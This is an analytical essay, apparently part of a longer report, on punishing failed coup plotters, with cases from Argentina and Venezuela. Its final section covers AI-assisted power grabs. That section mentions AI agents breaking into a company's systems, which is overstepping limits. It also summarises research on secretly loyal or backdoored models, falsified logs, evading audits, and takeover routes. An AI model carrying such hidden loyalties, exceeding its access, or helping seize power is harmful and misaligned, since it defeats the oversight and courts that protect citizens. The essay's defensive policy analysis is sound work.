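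The officers' grievance changed along with the government's response, which makes this sequence weaker evidence for punishment than it looks, even though the country, the army and some of the rebels were the same throughout. By 1990 the law and the pardons had freed most officers from the fear of prosecution, so few joined Seineldín, and many of his followers were sergeants. The rebels also killed two officers of a regiment they occupied, which made it easier for commanders to fire on them. Menem crushed the mutiny, but at the end of the same month he pardoned the imprisoned leaders of the dictatorship, and by then he had granted most of what the mutineers wanted.

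Later events help distinguish between these explanations. Argentina's Congress annulled the Due Obedience law in 2003, the Supreme Court struck it down in 2005, and courts have since convicted more than a thousand people of crimes under the dictatorship. No garrison rebelled, even though similar prosecutions had provoked mutinies in 1987. By then the army was smaller and poorer, and most of the accused had retired. The prosecutions were safe once the army could no longer resist them, so a government may do better to postpone a trial than to rule it out by law.

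None of the four mutinies fits the usual definition of a coup attempt well, because the rebels said they wanted to change the army's leaders, not the president. Their demands were also unusually easy to meet, whereas concessions cannot satisfy plotters who want to replace the government.

### Venezuela: a plotter who changed his method

Lieutenant Colonel Hugo Chávez led several army units against President Carlos Andrés Pérez on 4 February 1992. When the coup failed, the government let him appear on live television to tell his remaining men to surrender. He said that they had not achieved their aims "for now", and the broadcast made an unknown officer famous. Other officers attempted a second coup that November, while Chávez was in prison, so his arrest had not frightened them or broken up their networks.

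In March 1994 a new president, Rafael Caldera, released Chávez and stopped the case against him before any court had reached a verdict. Chávez was never convicted, though Chin and Wright, in Talking Points Memo, describe him as having been "convicted and jailed". Chávez had to leave the army. He won the presidential election of December 1998 with 56% of the vote and then used a new constitution and his control of the courts to weaken the checks on his power.

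The army attempted no coup between Chávez's release and his election, so a researcher who counted only later coup attempts would record Caldera's decision to release him as a success. Caldera had taken away Chávez's command but left him free to use his fame, which turned out to be more useful to him than the command.

Clemency alone explains little of Chávez's success with voters. Like Chávez, Tejero was well known from television and ran for office after his coup, but only about one voter in 700 chose his party. Most Spaniards wanted the democracy they had just gained, while many Venezuelans despised the two parties that had governed them since 1958. A banking collapse in 1994 and very low oil prices in 1998 made matters worse in Venezuela. Voters there were also ready to forgive another leader of the February coup, Francisco Arias Cárdenas, who won the governorship of the country's largest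 oil state in 1995.

A conviction might have kept Hugo Chávez off the ballot in Venezuela's 1998 presidential election, although another outsider could have benefited from the same public anger. In Argentina, Aldo Rico also turned to politics after losing his command. He became a member of Congress and then a mayor, but was never a serious candidate for the presidency.

### How harshly governments usually punish

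Political scientists have much larger samples than these, but mostly from dictatorships. By Bove and Rivera's count, roughly 80% of all coups between 1950 and 2004 took place in autocracies.

De Bruin and Sullivan cite an estimate, without naming its original source, that slightly over 60% of failed conspirators were imprisoned or executed. The estimate does not separate short prison terms from executions, and it depends heavily on who counts as a conspirator. Spain imprisoned all of the 23-F conspirators if only the three leaders count, but a small minority if every guard in Congress does. Still, the estimate suggests that Germany treated Kapp and his allies unusually leniently by later standards.

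Trials are common even where courts are not independent. *Strategies of Repression* (Shen-Bayh 2018) follows 2,563 people accused of plotting against the governments of Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Sierra Leone, Tanzania, Uganda and Zambia between 1957 and 1994. The data come from more than 2,000 British government documents and 5,000 newspaper reports, and include only people mentioned in at least two sources. The probability of going to trial was more than 90% for regime insiders, meaning soldiers and members of the ruling party, and 18% for members of the opposition. Most opposition members who were not tried were detained instead.

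Shen-Bayh attributes the gap to the risk of using violence against insiders. Members of a regime readily unite against an outside enemy, but some of them may sympathise with a rival from their own ranks. A public trial lets the ruler present the rival as a criminal and show everyone else that he is in charge. Idi Amin of Uganda relied on murder instead, and a mutiny by his vice-president's supporters in 1978 helped start the war that overthrew him.

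Clemency often followed these trials. Of the people who went to court, Shen-Bayh counted 956 who were imprisoned and 686 who received a pardon or a lighter sentence. Of those who never had a trial, 1,151 were imprisoned and 79 received clemency. The categories overlap because a prisoner can later receive a pardon, and secret detentions are probably missing from the record. France and Spain were not unusual in releasing prisoners early after a public verdict.

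Shen-Bayh also argues that a ruler can pardon an insider and even restore him to his post, since a man who has been tried is more likely to obey. Spain's experience suggests that relying on this is risky, because Tejero stayed in the Civil Guard after his trial in 1980 and stormed Congress nine months later. The study measures how rulers treat those they accuse, some of whom may have been innocent, not how often plotters try again. It excludes Botswana because the country was a stable democracy.

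Dictators also choose between penalties. Goldring and Matthews (2021), in *To Purge or Not to Purge?*, examined civilian and military elites in 16 autocratic regimes between 1922 and 2020. They argue that prison is the safest choice because exile leaves a dangerous rival in touch with his supporters and execution may provoke them to take revenge. They found moderate evidence that dictators favor prison, especially over execution, when they purge the most powerful elites, those who helped found the regime. French history illustrates both dangers. Lagaillarde and Susini founded the OAS in exile in Madrid, and Bastien-Thiry's execution gave the far right a martyr.

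### Do purges prevent coups or provoke them?

Two statistical studies seem to disagree. Easton and Siverson studied only leaders who had just survived a coup attempt and built a dataset of how severely each one punished the plotters. They linked harsher purges to longer rule for dictators but not for democratic leaders. Changes in military spending did not lengthen either group's rule, so paying the army more was no substitute for purges.

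Bove and Rivera (2015), in *Elite Co-optation, Repression, and Coups in Autocracies*, found instead that a coup was more likely where there were more purges. They used annual data on 114 autocracies from 1950 to 2004, a sample that includes 134 coups, and controlled for income, economic growth, earlier coups, protests, the size and funding of the army, and the type of regime. They reason that officers who fear being purged next have little to lose by attempting a coup first.

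The two results are compatible because the studies measure different things. Easton and Siverson ask what a leader should do after a coup attempt has exposed some of his enemies. Bove and Rivera include purges in ordinary years, when a ruler acts on suspicion. Their data, taken from New York Times reports, also include the jailing of opponents outside the regime. Because Bove and Rivera count only successful coups, they cannot tell whether purges lead to more attempts or make attempts more likely to succeed.

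The direction of causation is also uncertain. A dictator may purge because he senses a plot already under way, and the purge and the coup would then appear together without one causing the other. Bove and Rivera checked whether purges in earlier years predicted coups. Purges two and three years earlier were statistically significant predictors, but purges one year earlier were not. This makes simple reverse causation less likely, though a plot can take years to mature.

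Purges also predict coups less well than the headline result suggests. Bove and Rivera scored their model on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect prediction. The full model scored 0.849. The score fell to 0.777 without the variable for elected legislatures, and to 0.754 without purges as well. An elected legislature, which gives a dictator's rivals somewhere to bargain, added about three times as much to the score as purges did. They estimated that the risk of a coup was almost seven times higher in autocracies without one.

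Easton and Siverson's result is easy to misread when applied to a democracy because it concerns how long leaders stay in power. That is a sensible measure of success for a dictator but a poor one for an elected government, whose leaders usually leave office because they lose elections or retire. Punishing plotters could therefore protect a democracy without keeping its leader in power any longer. Calvo-Sotelo's government challenged the lenient sentences of 1982 and lost an election a few months later, but Spanish democracy survived.

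### What failed coups do to a political system

Dictators tend to gather power after a coup fails. In Libya, Muammar Gaddafi had shared power with a council of twelve officers since 1969. After some of them joined a failed coup in 1975, he reduced the council to five and later abolished it. Data on dictatorships in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010 fit the same pattern, as measured by an index of how far one person controls the security services, senior appointments and the ruling party. Military purges are one of the index's eight components, so a higher score after a failed coup could reflect purges alone. *Online Appendix for The Rush to Personalize* analyses the components separately and concludes that purges do not explain the result.

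Researchers disagree about how much a ruler learns from a failed coup. Some think it exposes disloyal factions and lets him remove them. *What Happens When Coups Fail?* (2022) argues that rulers still cannot identify their opponents, and so bring new officials into the centre of the regime. Spain fits the second view better, because the 1981 arrests exposed several networks but missed the one that planned the 1982 coup.

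Failed coups may also push dictators towards reform, but the evidence is thin. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne found that a failed coup in the previous three years roughly doubled an autocracy's chance of becoming a democracy. Powell, Smith and Chacha (2019) re-examined the 13 transitions behind this result in *Failed coups, democratization, and authoritarian entrenchment*. Six of them also followed a recent successful coup, and in another five a dictator had lost power in some other way, such as mass protests or assassination. Only Zambia and Madagascar remain, and Madagascar's president had apparently begun the transition before the failed coup.

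Powell and colleagues conclude that a failed coup usually strengthens whatever course a country was already on, because it gives the government both information about its opponents and a legal reason to dismiss them. De Gaulle used the 1961 putsch this way. Ebert's government had the same opportunity in 1920 and mostly did not take it. But the detailed cases Powell and colleagues use come from African countries and mostly concern autocracies beginning to open up, so they are only indirect evidence about established democracies.

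Freedom House's *Even When Coups Fail, the Effects Often Linger for Years* (2016) covers 20 countries that had a coup or an attempt between 2000 and 2013. Three years later, 11 had significantly worse scores for political rights and civil liberties, four showed no lasting change, and five had improved. Freedom House blames much of the damage on emergency powers, censorship and mass arrests, which are used both by governments that defeat a coup and by soldiers who win. But the paper does not separate failed coups from successful ones, or compare these countries with similar ones that had no coup.

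### What else could explain the outcomes

Wealth is the most obvious alternative explanation. By the economist Angus Maddison's estimates, income per person in France in 1961 and Spain in 1981 was about three times Germany's in 1920. Powell and colleagues cite research by the political scientist Michael Miller showing that wealth protects both democracies and dictatorships against coups. In 1997 Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi reported that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975, though Thailand's 2006 coup weakened that rule. Yet Finland in 1932 was poorer than Germany and kept its democracy, while Venezuela in the 1990s was about as rich as Spain had been in 1981. Bove and Rivera found that among autocracies, growth reduced the risk of coups, but income itself had no statistically significant effect.

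Plotters may also stop because they have lost their cause or won it. In France, Algerian independence ended the main reason for military revolt. Argentina's pardons had a similar effect by giving the plotters what they wanted. Spain is harder to explain this way. The plots stopped there even though ETA went on killing soldiers and police officers for many years after 1981 and the regions kept the self-government that the plotters hated. In Germany, the extreme right's great grievance, the Treaty of Versailles, was still in force after the trials ended.

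Army unity matters before any trial begins. Seeckt's troops would not fire on Ehrhardt's in 1920, whereas the Finnish army was ready to fight in 1932. The plotters' rank affects how an army divides, since a general can order units out while a major has to persuade them. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2023) found, in data on 474 coups between 1950 and 2020, that the prospects for democracy afterwards differed by whether senior, middle-ranking or junior officers had led the coup. Lüttwitz and Milans commanded troops, but Challe had retired, and Tejero led only the men he could gather. Some apparent effects of the sentences may therefore be due to who the plotters were.

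Foreign ties helped Spain, which was about to join the European Community, but foreign pressure can also provoke a coup. The Allies' demand that Germany disband its volunteer units led directly to the Kapp Putsch. Finland's democracy survived the 1932 revolt without a comparable alliance.

The hardest problem in comparing these cases is that strong governments can safely punish plotters, while weak ones often cannot. Suppose that 100 countries survive a coup attempt and that punishment has no effect on whether another coup follows. Fifty have strong governments, of which 80% punish the plotters and 10% face another coup. The other 50 have weak governments, of which 20% punish the plotters and 50% face another coup. The 50 governments that punish would then include 40 strong ones and 10 weak ones, and nine of the 50 (18%) could expect another coup. Of the 50 that do not punish, 21 (42%) could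 expect one. Punishment would appear to cut the risk by more than half, even though the whole difference comes from how strong the governments were.

Popularity can distort the comparison in the same way. Chin and Wright say failed coup leaders who escape punishment are more likely to make a political comeback, but a leader with millions of supporters is also harder to punish. They know of only one failed self-coup leader who kept his office, Nayib Bukele of El Salvador. He brought soldiers into the legislature in February 2020, and a year later his party won a supermajority.

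Finland and Argentina allow a rough comparison of the effects of government strength and harsh punishment, because the two did not always go together there. Finland's secure government imposed mild sentences, and the revolts ended. They also ended in Argentina under Menem, whose army obeyed him and who punished the rebels severely. Alfonsín, who could not count on his troops, faced one mutiny when he prosecuted officers and two more after he gave way. In these five revolts, the outcome followed the army's obedience more closely than the harshness of the punishment. However, this reasoning is partly circular, since the best evidence that a government was strong is that its soldiers obeyed it during the revolt. A fair test would need to measure the army's loyalty before the coup, when officers planning one have every reason to hide their disloyalty.

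## How a failed AI-assisted power grab might be punished

No court has yet tried anyone for an AI-assisted power grab, an illegal attempt to seize or keep state power in which AI systems do work that once needed many human helpers. Researchers have written a good deal about preventing one but very little about punishing it. Any account of how one might be punished therefore has to be inferred from earlier coups, such as those of 1920, 1961 and 1981. It also assumes that the attempt fails and that the government and courts still work afterward.

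### Who might attempt it

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the fullest account of the danger. It concerns future AI systems that outperform the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. The researchers think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects. Even a dictator now depends on soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey, as German civil servants refused Kapp in 1920. The paper describes three ways AI could remove that check.

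- **Loyalty to one leader.** An army or a government replaces people with AI systems that obey a single person. In one of their scenarios, a military hurriedly buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone deliberately trains a model to advance a particular person's or organisation's interests and hides this from its users and auditors, as *A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines it. AI systems with such a loyalty could build it into the next generation, until it reached the armed forces.
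- **Exclusive access.** A few people keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to hack military equipment, design weapons or plan a takeover.

The plotters wouldn't need the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out.

Newer work differs on which plotters to worry about most. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post from Forethought's newsletter, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. This assumes that AI far beyond human ability arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of the risk involves a head of government. Routes involving only a company leader add up to about 8%, mainly because a company would have to get past its own government. These figures are partly gut estimates, so the ranking is more useful than the percentages.

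*AI Integrity* (2026) puts more weight on the temptation facing executives and cites the frauds at Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as precedents. Those cases show that executives break the law when nobody checks them, but none of the three companies tried to take over a state.

Jake Steckler, a former US Army company commander, argues in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026) that seizing military power would be much harder than such scenarios imply. He points out that most American military equipment is guarded, offline and useless without a crew. He was responsible for about $400 million of this equipment, and AI agents could have disabled almost none of it even if they controlled the internet and the power grid. The Pentagon also adopts technology slowly, and used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. Steckler was writing about AI systems that act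 on their own, but human plotters would face the same obstacles. His argument applies less to a president, who already commands the crews.

### Fewer accomplices

Earlier plots needed many people, and some of them told the authorities what they knew. An officer who heard Tejero's plan in the Galaxia café reported it within days, and military commanders testified against Bolsonaro and Yoon. If a plotter relied on AI instead, prosecutors would have fewer witnesses, and there would be fewer people whom the threat of punishment could deter. Governments have also ended coups by offering leniency to the followers, but that would not work against a force of drones.

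But plotters will probably still need accomplices for some time. According to Forethought, giving a prominent AI system a secret loyalty still took so much technical work in 2025 that colleagues would probably notice. The danger grows as AI systems take over the work of building new ones. Until then, a plot would need a few engineers or security staff, and with so few people involved, one defector might provide most of the prosecution's evidence.

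German law already allows leniency for such a person. Under section 83a of the criminal code, in the English translation published by juris, a court may reduce or waive the penalty for high treason if the offender voluntarily abandons the crime and averts or substantially reduces the danger that others will carry it on. If the danger passes without the offender's help, earnest efforts to avert it are enough. The same applies to someone who has only helped to prepare the crime.

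Section 83a is weak because the judge decides on leniency only afterwards, so an engineer cannot know whether confessing will keep him out of prison. The OAS courier Vidart stopped giving evidence when a judge refused to honour the government's promise to release him. A law that guaranteed leniency to the first person to report a plot would give the engineer a stronger reason to come forward. It could require him to hand over passwords, the location of copied models and any phrase that activates a model's hidden loyalty.

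The United States relies on a threat instead. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, anyone who owes allegiance to the country, knows of treason and conceals it faces up to seven years in prison. They must report it to the president, a governor or a judge, so they have someone else to tell if the president is the plotter. But the duty covers only treason, which American law defines narrowly.

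Forethought proposes protected channels for human whistleblowers, and AI systems that alert independent outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup. Such an alert would be a good reason to open an investigation but poor evidence by itself, because AI systems can misread a request and a plotter could fake a request to frame a rival.

### Taking away the means to try again

France dissolved three parachute regiments after the 1961 putsch so that no new plotter could use them. The equivalent step against an AI developer would start with the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so imprisoning an executive achieves little if an ally has a copy or the executive's passwords still work. Milans had no tanks left to offer the plotters who visited him in custody, but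 a prisoner with a smuggled phone and a working account might still have access to the model.

Investigators would have to find every copy of the AI models involved, cancel the plotters' credentials and cut off their access to data centres. Versions without safety restrictions, which companies use for research and testing, would be the most urgent to find. A commenter beneath *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post announcing the Forethought report, accepts that companies could mostly do without such versions, making them only for particular tests and deleting them afterwards. Investigators would then have fewer to look for.

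A hidden loyalty in AI systems already used by ministries or the army would be harder to remove. Forethought recommends taking a digital fingerprint of a model's weights straight after training and checking later that it hasn't changed. This would reveal later tampering but not a loyalty added during training.

Experiments suggest that a failed coup would make it somewhat easier to find secret loyalties in AI models. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports tests of whether auditors could expose deliberately compromised models of three sizes only by questioning them. Auditors did better when they knew whom the model served, as investigators would after a coup, but their success rate remained low. Checking the training data for poisoned examples worked much better, so governments have good reason to make companies keep that data.

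If doubts about an AI system remain, the safest course is to replace it with one trained before the plot began and to distrust everything the suspect system helped to build. This would leave the state without some of its tools for a while. The state should also keep a sealed copy of each suspect model, because the defence is entitled to examine the evidence, and a government that destroyed the only copy could be accused of inventing the plot.

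### When the state needs the offender's company

Ebert could not arrest the officers who had deserted him in March 1920 because he needed them in the Ruhr. A government could be in the same position with an AI company. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues that if one company pulls far ahead of its rivals, the police and the military may have to rely on that company for defence against threats created with AI. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) compares a government whose AI obeyed the company's chief executive to one run by foreign double agents.

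History suggests removing the leader but keeping the institution. A court could replace the chief executive with an administrator so that the company keeps running during the trial. But this is safe only if the company's AI systems can be trusted. If they are secretly loyal to the defendant, he could use them to attempt another power grab.

The executive could also offer a password or the location of a backdoor in return for immunity, just as Tejero used his hostages to bargain. The government should still insist on a trial, as Spain did with Tejero. It could offer a shorter sentence for full disclosure, but it should not let the executive return to the company, and it should not grant an amnesty before the facts are known. If it cannot safely prosecute at once, it can postpone the trial.

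A second supplier would improve the government's position more than skilful negotiation would. Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI from several independent projects, and warns that separate contractors offer no protection if they all use one project's AI to design their products. Steckler's account of slow military adoption suggests that the United States still has time to arrange this.

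### Logs as evidence

AI companies can record what each user asks a model to do, and these logs might replace some of the missing witnesses. Courts have convicted plotters on written evidence before, including the Spanish colonels of 1982. Forethought wants companies to log and review how their own staff use powerful models, because some misuse is visible only across many sessions.

The logs are weak evidence if the suspect controls them. A chief executive may have the authority to switch logging off or delete records, and an AI system secretly loyal to that executive could falsify them. Copies held from the start by an outside auditor or a court would be far more convincing to a judge.

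Even a perfect log records only what someone asked for, not why. An executive could say that he was only testing the model's safeguards. That would be harder to disprove than Colonel Muñoz Gutiérrez's story about a tactical exercise, since auditors do build models with hidden loyalties to study them. It would help to make researchers register such experiments beforehand, so that anyone who ran an unregistered one would have to explain why.

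### Deterrence when success looks likely

In the simple model of deterrence, a plotter acts if pV > (1 − p)sC. Suppose that control of the most capable AI leads him to put his chance of success, p, at 0.9. He then acts if

0.9V > 0.1sC

At p = 0.9, the expected penalty after failure, sC, would have to exceed nine times the value of success, V, to stop him. At p = 0.5 it would have to exceed only V, and at p = 0.1 only a ninth of V. Courts can't raise the penalty beyond life in prison or, in some countries, death. The prize may also be larger than in an ordinary coup, since Forethought thinks AI could keep a ruler in power indefinitely. Punishment alone would therefore deter very little.

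Deterrence depends on what the plotter believes about his chances, even if he is wrong. An overoptimistic forecast from his own AI system would make him harder to deter and more likely to end up in court.

Catching him earlier changes the calculation. Let q be the chance that investigators discover the plot during its preparation, and suppose that punishment is certain and costs him C at either stage. With p still at 0.9, he goes ahead if

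(1 − q)(0.9V − 0.1C) > qC

| Chance of discovery during preparation (q) | Penalty needed to deter him |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9V |
| 0.1 | 4.3V |
| 0.25 | 2.1V |
| 0.5 | 0.8V |

A 10% chance of early discovery halves the penalty needed, and a 50% chance cuts it by about 90%. Even if nobody discovers the plot in advance, security that lowers p from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces the penalty needed from 9V to V. These numbers are illustrative, but they are a reason to prefer spending on audits and security to lengthening sentences. Another reason, given by Forethought, is that many potential plotters may be opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance.

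The table is also based on the assumption that preparing a takeover is a serious crime. According to Forethought, some of the steps, such as inserting a secret loyalty into an AI system, may not be illegal.

### Do treason laws cover a seizure by software?

Most laws against overthrowing a government date from a time when doing so required armed men. These are the main American and German provisions, from the U.S. Code and the juris translation:

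| Crime | What prosecutors must prove | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| US treason | Levying war against the United States, or aiding its enemies | Death, or at least 5 years; ban on federal office |
| US rebellion or insurrection | Inciting, assisting or joining one | Up to 10 years; ban on federal office |
| US seditious conspiracy | Two or more people agreeing to overthrow the government or oppose its authority by force | Up to 20 years |
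| German high treason | Undertaking to change the constitutional order by force or threat of force | Life, or at least 10 years; 1 to 10 years in less serious cases |
| German preparation of high treason | Preparing a specific undertaking of that kind | 1 to 10 years |

A plotter who sends armed drones to surround a parliament is using force, even if an AI is flying them. A takeover in which nobody is hurt is harder to classify. For example, an executive might lock ministers out of their computers and take over payments and official communications, while the AI systems that run the ministries start obeying him.

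In *Treason and Cyberwarfare* (2017), Carlton Larson, a scholar of treason law, proposes comparing each cyberattack with its nearest physical equivalent. Larson thinks that hacking the Pentagon to launch a missile at Washington would easily count as levying war, and so would disabling the national power grid. Hacking a voting machine would not, because it resembles stuffing a ballot box. By this test, it is unclear whether the silent takeover of the ministries would count, because it resembles both an armed occupation of government buildings and a very large fraud.

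American treason law poses two further obstacles to conviction. The Supreme Court held in 1807 that levying war requires "an actual assemblage of men". Chief Justice John Marshall added that one armed man sailing down the Ohio to attack New Orleans would not be levying war. Larson says judges today could still require a group, or could treat the group as merely the form that force took in 1807. He observes that it seems silly to fear three men with guns more than one man with a nuclear bomb in a suitcase. The Constitution also requires a confession in open court or two witnesses to the same act, so even a clear video would not be enough, and someone working alone at a computer may have no witnesses.

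Seditious conspiracy does not require such witnesses, but it does require at least two conspirators. An executive who gave orders only to AI systems arguably would not have conspired with anyone. The insurrection provision mentions neither force nor a second person, so it may fit best. But prosecutors have hardly ever used it, and Jack Smith did not use it against Trump because he lacked a precedent.

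German law requires force or the threat of force, which would cover a plotter who controls armed drones without firing them. Under a separate provision, reproduced by UNODC, it is an offence to coerce the president or members of constitutional bodies by "force or a threat of serious harm". A threat to shut down hospitals unless parliament obeyed would fit this provision more easily than the first. But a takeover without force or threats might fall outside both.

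American prosecutors would probably charge the plotter with a lesser crime than treason or insurrection, such as computer crime or fraud. Larson expects this, and *Terrorism Not Treason* notes that prosecutors charged treason only once in two decades of international terrorism cases. A lesser charge would be easier to prove, but a conviction would not bar the plotter from federal office, as one for treason or insurrection would. The plotter could then run for president, as Chávez did after his failed coup in Venezuela.

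Building a powerful AI system is not in itself a crime against the state. *AI labs wouldn't be convicted of treason or sedition*, a forum post, argues that prosecutors would have to prove a definite intention and agreement, and that most talk about what AI might do is protected speech. These limits are sensible because without them a government could jail any developer it feared.

An executive who plotted a power grab might also claim that the AI had acted on its own and exceeded its orders. This defence would differ from that of the junior officers at Campamento, who blamed their superiors' orders. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* argued that no criminal offence squarely fitted what had happened, and proposed a new one for companies.

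Parliaments could close much of this gap by making it a crime to unlawfully take over the functions of government by any means, or to put a hidden loyalty into a system meant for public use. They would have to do so before any attempt, because neither country allows a new criminal offence to apply to earlier conduct.

### Rules for AI, and for the government that controls it

Companies can also train their systems to refuse to help with power grabs. Forethought wants developers to forbid helping with coups, evading security or inserting secret loyalties, both in their published rules for model behaviour and in their contracts with governments. O'Keefe et al. (2025) argue that AI agents in government should obey core constitutional and criminal law, and be loyal to their users only within those limits. Cotra would require companies to sell outsiders any model they use themselves, and to train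 models to obey the law over the company. A third party would check both.

Such rules would also help at a trial. An executive who had ordered staff to remove a safeguard against coups could hardly claim that he had misunderstood what the system might do.

But obedience to the law is a weaker safeguard when people disagree about what the law is. Forethought acknowledges that AI systems may be unable to determine what to do when authorities disagree in a constitutional crisis, and that systems trained to defer completely to a court would allow the judges to stage a coup. A leader may also act within the law. De Gaulle's decisions under Article 16 were lawful, so a law-abiding AI system would have carried them out.

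A government that had just survived an AI-assisted power grab would have strong reasons to demand emergency control of the AI systems involved, and might then use them to entrench itself. According to FAI's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, the only American agencies able to check models for hidden loyalties belong to the executive branch, which also has enormous leverage over the companies. FAI's *Conflict of Interest* argues that the executive may not have to ask for what it wants, because companies seeking contracts or quick approvals will anticipate its wishes. It proposes an independent technical team under Congress. A reader replying to Cotra thought the state was more likely to nationalise AI companies, fully or partially, than to be overpowered by one, and that the executive would then decide what the most advanced models are trained to do.

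De Gaulle eventually gave up his emergency powers, but a government with emergency control of AI could keep that control after its legal authority expired, because it might have trained the systems to stay loyal to it. A legislature granting such powers could set a short time limit and let the government isolate or switch off suspect systems but not retrain them for its own use. It could also give a court and the opposition parties access to the logs from the first day.
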